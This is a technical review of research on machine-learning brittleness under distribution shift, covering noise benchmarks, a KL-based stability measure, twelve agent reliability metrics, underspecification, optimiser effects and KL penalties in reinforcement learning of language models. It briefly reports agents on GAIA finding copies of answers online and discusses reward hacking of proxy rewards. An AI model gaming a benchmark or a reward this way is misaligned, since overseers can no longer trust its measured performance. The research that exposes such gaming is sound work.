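A single out-of-distribution score measures performance at only one level of shift, and performance can change sharply just beyond that level. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten steps, raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 each time, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and on digits with the mildest noise, using both standard training and more than 20 methods meant to help a model generalise to new kinds of data.

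For each method, they chose the three of 20 models that did best at the fourth noise level and followed them to the next two. An engineer who had no test data beyond the fourth level might choose the same way. Their average accuracies include the following:

| Method and network | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
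| CAD, small network | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| VREx, small network | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |

At a noise level of 0.32, CAD, which discourages features specific to one training set, was slightly ahead of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Two noise steps higher, CAD was more than 10 points behind. VREx, which tries to equalise the loss across training sets, did well with the small network but lost half its accuracy in one step with the larger one. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, fell from 74.0% to 29.9% over the same two steps with the small network. Training for the worst known group did not protect it against noise stronger than that in any of the groups.

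Li and colleagues trace these differences to what the networks had learned. Ordinary training led networks to rely on small local details of the digits, which predict the answer well until noise destroys them. CAD relied more on a digit's overall shape. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, so testing them without noise would not have shown the difference.

Testing only under severe conditions isn't enough to measure robustness either. Training on strongly shifted data sometimes made models robust to every milder shift, but in other cases it helped little with milder shifts or reduced accuracy under them. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, could adapt almost perfectly to some new tasks but then lose more accuracy than models trained from scratch under a mild shift that was rare in its pretraining data.

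How abrupt a decline looks depends partly on the scale. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 lost 13 points in the first step in the table and 29 in the next, so the decline seems to speed up. On a logit scale, the losses were about 2.0 and 1.5, so the decline slowed slightly.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to more realistic images. It used an image generator to apply 14 changes of weather or visual style, each at five levels. Snow, for example, could range from a light dusting to a layer that buried the object. Across more than 40 classifiers, the ranking changed with the type and strength of the shift.

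Dünkel and colleagues also record each image's failure point, the lowest level of shift at which a classifier gets it wrong:

failure point = min{s : prediction for the image at level s ≠ correct class}

The spread of failure points distinguishes gradual from sudden decline. Suppose one classifier fails on an additional 10% of images at each of five levels, with earlier failures persisting, and another fails on none until the fifth level, when it fails on 50%. Both have the same accuracy at the fifth level, but only the gradual decline would have given an operator any warning.

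A failure point records only the first error, so it doesn't show whether the classifier recovers at a higher level. The generator can also distort an image so much that the original object is no longer there. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removed 88% of such images in a hand-labelled test set, but it also discarded 12% of the valid ones. Filtering errors can therefore make a classifier look more or less brittle than it is.

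### The smallest harmful shift

A team may know what loss it cannot accept without knowing how far conditions will change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore start from the loss. They define a system's stability at a threshold y as the size of the smallest shift that raises its average loss to y:

stability(y) = min KL(Q ‖ P) over all distributions Q with an average loss of at least y

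P is the distribution of cases under current conditions, and Q is a shifted one. A low value means a small shift is enough to cause trouble. This measure is unrelated to algorithmic stability, which concerns what happens when one training example is replaced.

The smallest harmful shift has the same form as the best distribution under a KL penalty, with loss in place of reward and a multiplier λ in place of 1/beta. The right λ is the one that brings the average loss to y. Namkoong and colleagues use an equivalent formula that requires a search over only one number:

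stability(y) = max over λ of {λy − ln(average under P of exp(λ × loss))}

With right-or-wrong scoring, the result depends only on the error rate. If a system errs in 10% of cases and the threshold is 30%, the smallest shift makes errors three times as common:

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15 nats

Every system with a 10% error rate gets this value, so the calculation adds nothing to what the error rate already shows.

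The measure is more informative when losses are graded, because it can then distinguish between systems with the same error rate and average cost. For example, two billing systems might each make an error in 10% of cases, at an average of $100 per error, or $10 per case. In one system, every error costs $100. In the other, half the errors cost $20 and half cost $180. Raising the average cost to $30 per case again takes a shift of 0.15 nats for the system with equal errors. It takes only 0.08 nats for the system with unequal errors, because the shift can concentrate on the expensive ones, raising them from 5% of cases to 16%.

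Classifiers can have graded losses too, if analysts treat the error rate for each kind of input as the loss. In the clinic described earlier, the error rate is 2% in the large group and 60% in the small one, or 4.9% overall. The overall rate reaches 20% if the small group grows from 5% to 31% of patients, a shift of 0.35 nats. A model with a 4.9% error rate in both groups would stay at 4.9% overall however the mix changed.

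Namkoong and colleagues give a practical reason to look beyond the average. They trained two models on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare resources. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply on data from later years.

KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes cases that the old one rules out. The measure therefore covers only shifts that make known kinds of case more common, and it cannot detect a shortcut that has never failed in the available data.

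Stability is also hard to estimate at severe thresholds, because the estimate depends on rare, high-loss cases. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, stability at a threshold y is y − 1 − ln y, so tripling the average loss takes 0.90 nats. Halving the estimate's error takes roughly four times as much data at a threshold of 2 and roughly 16 times as much at a threshold of 4. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimation method can avoid this slowdown across all loss distributions with similar tails.

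### Twelve metrics for AI agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a classifier. It might complete a booking correctly today and charge the wrong amount tomorrow, or stop working because a database has changed its date format. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts, with twelve metrics in all:

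| Part | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action frequencies of two runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs, divided by the length of the longer one |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average ratio of standard deviation to mean) for cost, time and similar quantities |
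| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data and tools / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence |
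| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity among tasks with a violation |

Only the three robustness metrics measure brittleness. They are accuracy ratios that cover ordinary variation and faults but not deliberate attacks. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good average scores can't hide rare but severe failures.

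The outcome formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails gets the same perfect consistency score of 1 as one that always succeeds.

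The study's five runs per task also inflate the scores of inconsistent agents, because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and one with a 50% chance would score 0.2 instead of 0. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so consistency scores from the preprint are too low.

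The two action metrics compare which actions an agent takes and the order in which it takes them. The first uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. The second uses edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose an agent searches, reads and answers in one run, then reads, searches and answers in another. It takes the same actions in both runs, so the first metric is 1. The edit distance is 2 out of a possible 3, so the second metric is only 0.33.

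For the prompt metric, the language model GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction that kept its meaning but added typos, abbreviations and other features of casual writing. The environment test renamed fields and changed date and time formats. The fault test triggered timeouts and other errors on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode then retries each failed call up to three times, and these retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The agent therefore has to handle errors on only about 2% of calls, so a high fault score is weak evidence of robustness.

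The predictability metrics use the agent's own rating of its confidence after each task. An agent that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. For the safety metrics, GPT-4o searched the records for violations and graded their severity. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this adds another possible source of error.

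### What the agent scores show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings and GPT-5.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). Agents running these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches, file handling and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The researchers excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors.

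Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker's entries for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give a more detailed comparison of an early model with two later ones:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
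| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. How small depends on how the gains are measured, since even the weakest model started with a reliability of 0.69. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 made 74% fewer errors than Claude 3 Haiku, and its shortfall from perfect reliability was 63% smaller. On GAIA, it made 57% fewer errors, and its shortfall was 32% smaller. Reliability therefore lagged clearly behind accuracy on GAIA's open-ended tasks, but only modestly on τ-bench's structured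 ones.

Little of that lag comes from brittleness. Robustness was already high for most models, and Claude 3 Haiku was as robust as GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. But Claude 3 Haiku, another weak model with little accuracy to lose, solved only about a fifth of the 26 tasks, so its robustness ratio is based on very few successes.

Rewording the prompt reduced most models' accuracy more than technical faults did. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy. Most agents were less sensitive to rewording on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads an instruction there still takes one of a few valid actions, whereas on GAIA it can start an entirely different search. GPT-5.2 was an exception on technical faults, keeping only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools failed.

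Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and consistency did not improve steadily with ability. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.5, largely because Haiku failed most tasks every time. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, but discrimination rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. The newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate much more closely, though it was little better at distinguishing failures from successes. On τ-bench, the share of tasks without a violation rose from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 95% for GPT-5.2. The violations that did occur were only slightly less severe.

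In *New Paper*, an essay on the preliminary results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that high enough accuracy could make reliability irrelevant, but they expect high-stakes autonomous work to require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they doubt a straight-line projection of the trend, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years.

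Flaws in a benchmark can distort these scores. When the answer key is wrong, an agent's correct answer is marked as an error, which makes the agent look overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. On GAIA, some agents found copies of the answers online. For the final version of the study, the researchers blocked known copies and closed two other leaks.

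The newer models in that version followed the earlier trend. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although GPT-5.5 scored above GPT-5.2 at its default setting. As of late November 2026, the tracker included no model released after May.

Toloka, a company that sells AI data, tested 18 models on office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on all five attempts at only 52% of the tasks. This share, called pass^5, depends on both ability and consistency. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 33%, while one that always solved the same 80% of tasks would score 80%.

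None of these comparisons isolates a stability constraint, because the models also differ in size, data and training methods.

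## What evidence would support or refute the claim

Two models trained in exactly the same way can have the same test score and still behave very differently when conditions change. This is the main obstacle to testing the brittleness hypothesis. If a model is brittle after someone loosens a constraint, the cause may be the looser constraint or just chance variation in that training run.

### Equal scores, unequal models

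*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate b and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of b − 1/D per day, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, as does 0.7 with 2 days. But 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with 4.5% with the second.

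Neural networks have millions of unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. Then they tested all the models on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets:

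| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 models typically differ by about 11 points. Ordinary accuracy barely predicted which ResNet-50 would perform best on pixelated images. The seed affected results much less on ObjectNet, which is closer to the changes a deployed system might meet.

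D'Amour and colleagues also found variation among 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that they trained to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions did about equally well at this, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. An example of such a conflict is that doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink. A classifier can score higher by using the ink, so every well-trained model should acquire the same fault.

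If a constraint had kept a model from using ink marks on the skin, loosening it should raise the test score and make models trained from different seeds all fail in the same way on unmarked skin. If the constraint had only narrowed the choice among equally good models, loosening it should leave the test score unchanged and make models trained from different seeds differ more under distribution shift.

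The second case fits the hypothesis poorly, because leaving out the constraint brings no short-term gain. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary example from a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. Removing the time from the inputs, an extreme limit on the model's sensitivity to it, left in-distribution performance unchanged. They conclude that when underspecification is the main problem, adding constraints should not lower in-distribution performance.

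Their experiments show how much difference chance alone can make, but they do not show that constraints reduce brittleness in general, because they mostly changed the seed and never loosened a constraint in steps. Ganesh (2023) also varied the training settings in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Accuracy across 65 face classifiers spanned 1.12 points on the original dataset but 3.51 points on a different one. The network's architecture had the largest effect on the second figure, but the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update) also mattered. Ganesh links this to earlier work on the benefits of larger learning rates. If larger steps make models more robust, the hypothesis is wrong about at least one limit on step size.

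### How training chooses among equal models

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can affect which of many equally accurate models training produces. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp also divide each step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can still move quickly.

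Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared these optimisers on seven image datasets. They tried a wide range of learning rates, switched off weight decay and averaged three runs for each optimiser. The results for three datasets show how much the effect varied:

| Dataset | Clean images, plain | Clean images, Adam | Noisy images, plain | Noisy images, Adam |
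|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 89.4% | 89.8% | 67.2% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 68.7% | 58.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.5% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns that hardly vary across the training images, such as very fine ones. Training does little to constrain how a model responds to these patterns, so the choice of optimiser can matter, as a made-up example with two-pixel images shows. Suppose the pixels always have brightness 2a and a, and the correct output is 5a. Starting from zero, gradient descent and a simplified adaptive optimiser both learn to fit every training image exactly, but with different weights. Gradient descent moves the two weights in a ratio of 2 to 1 and ends with weights of 2 and 1. The adaptive optimiser moves both weights by the same amount and ends with about 1.67 for each.

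If we now brighten the first pixel by 1 and darken the second by 2, a change that never occurs in training, the first model's output changes by 2 − 2 = 0 and the second's by 1.67 − 3.33 = −1.67. The adaptive optimiser has made its model sensitive to a change that the training data did not constrain. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about deliberate attacks, showing that in a specially constructed learning problem, the solution from plain gradient descent resists them better.

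This mechanism explains the direction of the effect in real networks better than its size. Networks trained with plain gradient descent had lower upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, networks trained with Adam had a bound only 4% higher, but their average accuracy under noise and attacks was about 10 points lower.

The comparison supports the third premise for artificial noise, since the clean scores were nearly equal. It supports the first more weakly, because Adam's clean accuracy was higher on six of the seven datasets, but only by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Gradient descent in effect makes each weight's movement depend on the size of its gradient, and Adam weakens that dependence. But swapping optimisers changes much else about training, so the experiment doesn't isolate a stability constraint. The result also depends on other parts of the network.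 When Ma and colleagues added normalisation layers to the CIFAR-10 networks, the gap under noise shrank from 10 points to 4, and both optimisers produced much less robust models. These tests also don't show what would happen under natural shifts, because robustness to artificial changes is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

Models with the same outputs can also differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". In these, a network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms (fracture), and parts that should be independent interfere with one another (entanglement).

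Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking favourites from 15 at a time while an evolutionary algorithm mutated the underlying networks and gradually enlarged them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers, then trained a randomly initialised network of the same shape to reproduce the picture by gradient descent.

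Both networks drew effectively the same skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, whereas the trained network showed it only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. Disorganised representations also appeared in networks with a more common type of neuron.

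The two networks give the same colours across the whole picture, so testing them on different pixels would not distinguish them. The comparison is therefore not evidence of brittleness under distribution shift. The networks differ when their weights change, so the comparison is more relevant to systems that continue learning. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to learn new things less easily, but they changed weights one at a time and did not train either network on a second picture.

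The comparison is also weak evidence about constraints, because evolution and gradient descent differed in how the networks grew, who guided the search and whether there was a fixed target. The target may matter most. Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* also used evolution, but with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human guidance. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same disorganisation. Kumar and colleagues say that carefully chosen regularisation might help, but they did not test it.

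Evidence from large language models is harder to interpret. GPT-3 (2020) added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that the newer model may have learned one general way of counting, or may have separate methods that cover more cases. We cannot tell which from behaviour alone, so a test of their hypothesis has to examine a network's internals or train it further.

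### A fair test

To test the brittleness hypothesis fairly, experimenters would loosen one constraint in steps while keeping data and compute the same. For a KL penalty, they might train models with a beta of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0. If the hypothesis is right, brittleness should tend to grow as the constraint loosens. Testing several values could also reveal that a moderate penalty works better than a strong one or none, which a comparison of "on" and "off" would miss.

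Keeping the learning rate fixed isolates the effect of beta, but a rate that works well at one beta may work badly at another. The experimenters could therefore run the test twice, once with a fixed rate and once with the rate tuned separately for each beta, using the same number of trials. They should tune only on in-distribution data, because choosing settings that do well under the test shifts would hide the brittleness they want to measure.

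The experimenters would also need to compare models with equal in-distribution scores. They could save models throughout training and match those with the same score, but this tends to select earlier models from the runs that learn fastest, and stopping early is itself a constraint. They would therefore need to compare the final models too, using effective robustness to adjust for their different scores. To test the second premise, they would also need a measure of the true reward that is not used in training, such as human judgements or checks against correct answers.

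Before training starts, researchers should write down which distribution shifts they will test, from mild to severe, and what level of performance counts as failure. After training, they should test the models repeatedly on newer data. If the system will keep learning in use, the test should include that further training, because a drop in performance may appear only after many updates.

### A worked example

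Suppose experimenters train five models with a constraint and five with a looser version of it, each with a different seed. All ten score 85% in-distribution. Under a distribution shift chosen in advance, the tightly constrained models average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the loosely constrained models average 64% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The standard error of the difference is

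√(1²/5 + 4²/5) = √3.4 ≈ 1.8 points

The observed difference of 6 points is about 3.3 times this. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 11 points. The looser constraint probably makes the models more brittle under this shift, but the effect could be minor or severe.

The larger spread also matters. If accuracy is normally distributed, about 16% of the looser models would score below 60%, compared with almost none of the constrained ones. About 7% of the looser models would score above 70%, the constrained average. An engineer who trained only one looser model might therefore conclude that the constraint was useless, or that removing it was disastrous. In-distribution scores wouldn't identify the more robust models, since all the models score 85%.

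This pattern suggests that the constraint excluded some fragile solutions that ordinary testing could not detect. It fits underspecification better than a structural conflict, which should make the looser models all fail in much the same way. But five runs are too few to measure rare failures, and more seeds would reduce uncertainty only about this shift. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's results on one stress test were often a poor guide to its results on another, so the experimenters would need to test several kinds of shift before drawing a broader conclusion.

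The example supports the third premise but not the first, because the looser models scored no higher on in-distribution data. An engineer would have no reason to loosen this constraint unless loosening it saved time or money.

### Results that would count against each premise

A fair test could support some premises and refute others. Any verdict would apply only to the constraint, system and shifts tested:

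| Premise | Supporting result | Refuting result | Inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loosening the constraint raises measured performance | The score rises over several steps, by more than it varies between seeds | The score stays level or falls at every step, even with good tuning | The score rises in a single run |
| 2. Beyond some point, the rise no longer reflects what the designers wanted | The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls | Both rewards keep rising until no constraint remains | The experimenters measure only the proxy reward |
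| 3. At equal scores, the less constrained system loses more under distribution shift | It does worse under most of the planned shifts, and the gap grows as the constraint loosens | It does equally well, within a narrow margin set in advance, or better | The confidence interval includes both no difference and a large loss |
| 4. The losses are abrupt and large | Performance falls below the failure threshold between one level of shift, or one test date, and the next | Performance declines gradually or stays above the threshold | The experimenters test only one level of shift |

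Refuting the third premise requires evidence that any gap is too small to matter, not just a failure to find one. Suppose the experimenters decide that a gap of less than 2 points is too small to matter. With the standard deviations in the worked example, five seeds per group give a margin of error of almost 5 points, so a harmful gap would still be possible even if the observed difference were zero. They would need about 19 seeds per group to bring the margin below 2 points.

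### Confounders

Poor tuning can produce a false result in either direction. If the learning rate suits the constrained model but is too high without the constraint, the unconstrained model may do badly because of the learning rate. If the constrained model has been tuned less, removing the constraint may appear to improve performance when better tuning would have produced the same gain.

A penalty may also fail to constrain anything, like the faulty KL penalty that Shah and colleagues identified. Lowering beta would then seem harmless because the penalty had never worked. To catch this, experimenters can measure the trained models' KL divergence from the reference model. If it doesn't change with beta, they may not have loosened the constraint. A working penalty can also appear unnecessary if another constraint, such as a low learning rate, already keeps the model close to its starting point.

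Unequal starting scores can look like a difference in brittleness if the experimenters compare raw drops in accuracy instead of effective robustness.

Choosing which shifts to report after seeing the results is misleading. Suppose a constraint has no effect on robustness, and researchers test it on 20 independent shifts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. They have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Reporting only the shifts with an apparent effect could make a harmless change look dangerous, while reporting only the others could hide a real danger. Researchers can prevent both errors by publishing the list of shifts before training and every result afterward.

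## Short-term gains from removing constraints in reinforcement learning

Engineers who train language models on mathematics and programming have deliberately loosened or removed several stability constraints. Their results are directly relevant to the first premise, that loosening a constraint raises measured performance in the short run. A program can check the answers in these tasks, so the reward is much harder to exploit than the simulated listener's reward in the gaze experiment.

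### One clipped update

Most of these experiments start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Training maximises the average over tokens of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − beta × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

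The first part is PPO's clipped objective and the second is the KL penalty. The clipped objective rewards making tokens from better-than-average answers more likely, up to a limit. Because it takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping can lower the objective but never raise it. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which may be thousands of updates old.

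Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A token in a right answer had a probability of 20% when the model wrote it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised this to 30%, so its ratio is 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the unclipped product is 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.08, which stays the same if the token's probability changes slightly, so this term no longer raises the probability. Without clipping, the term would keep raising it, with a weight of 2.60.

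If the same token had come from a wrong answer, the two products would be −0.87 and −0.69. The minimum is then −0.87, the unclipped product, so training can still lower a probability that has risen too far.

The KL penalty still applies to the clipped token. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 10%, the penalty for choosing it is beta × ln(0.3 / 0.1), or 1.10 × beta. At a beta of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0011, far smaller than an advantage of 1.73, although these penalties add up over a long answer.

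### Why teams dropped the KL penalty

Yu and colleagues (2025) left out the KL penalty in *DAPO*, an openly published recipe for training reasoning models. They argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so there is no need to penalise that movement. DAPO kept clipping but raised its upper limit.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for leaving out the penalty. Some developers have abandoned the penalty because it requires a full copy of the reference model in memory, according to *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025). There is also less reward hacking for the penalty to prevent when the reward is checkable.

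Published practice is now mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a beta of 0.001 for its reasoning model R1 (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR*), but many later recipes set beta to zero. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so on the grounds that the penalty constrains learning, and cites several large training systems that made the same choice.

The *Stable Asynchrony* runs kept other constraints in place, including weight decay, gradient clipping and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Melo and colleagues add that typical recipes rely on low learning rates and thousands of answers per update. The experiments below used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

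### What a lower penalty does to scores

Shah and colleagues tested the penalty most directly. They trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on MATH, a set of competition problems, with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model wrote five answers per question and trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With both versions of the penalty that trained stably, a lower beta gave higher accuracy on held-out MATH problems. Raising beta also reduced Qwen's scores on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training data.

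This supports the first premise for a correctly working KL penalty. It is also weak evidence against the third, because the less constrained models did better on unfamiliar subjects too. But science questions with checkable answers differ only modestly from mathematics, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the models' different scores on MATH.

The result depended on how the software computed the penalty. Computing KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so engineers estimate it from the answers the model writes. One estimate, K1, is ln(q/p) for each token, where q is the trained model's probability and p the reference model's. Another, K3, is p/q − 1 − ln(p/q), which has the same average but usually varies less.

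An equal average does not guarantee an equal effect on training. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the trained model now lands heads 90% of the time. If the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, the two versions charge the following amounts, before multiplying by beta:

| Estimate | Charge for heads | Charge for tails | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
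| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

K1 penalizes heads and rewards tails, which pushes the coin back towards the fair reference. K3 penalizes tails, which have become too rare, far more than heads, and so pushes the coin further from the reference.

When Shah and colleagues subtracted K3 from the reward, both language models collapsed partly or completely at every beta they tried. Adding K1 to the loss, where its gradient averages zero, destabilised Llama at every beta except 0.1 and Qwen at some values. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused this.

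The stable versions were K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. K3 in the loss amounts to penalising KL(reference ‖ trained) for each token, with the two distributions swapped. K1 in the reward did better overall. At a beta of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 19% on the science questions and 6% on mathematics. For Llama, it was 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics. An experiment that finds a KL penalty harmful may therefore have tested a faulty version of it.

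### Training on stale answers

To save time, many teams generate answers on some machines while other machines update the model, so the answers come from a version of the model that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable with either working version of the penalty at a beta of 0.005. A similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH showed the same pattern.

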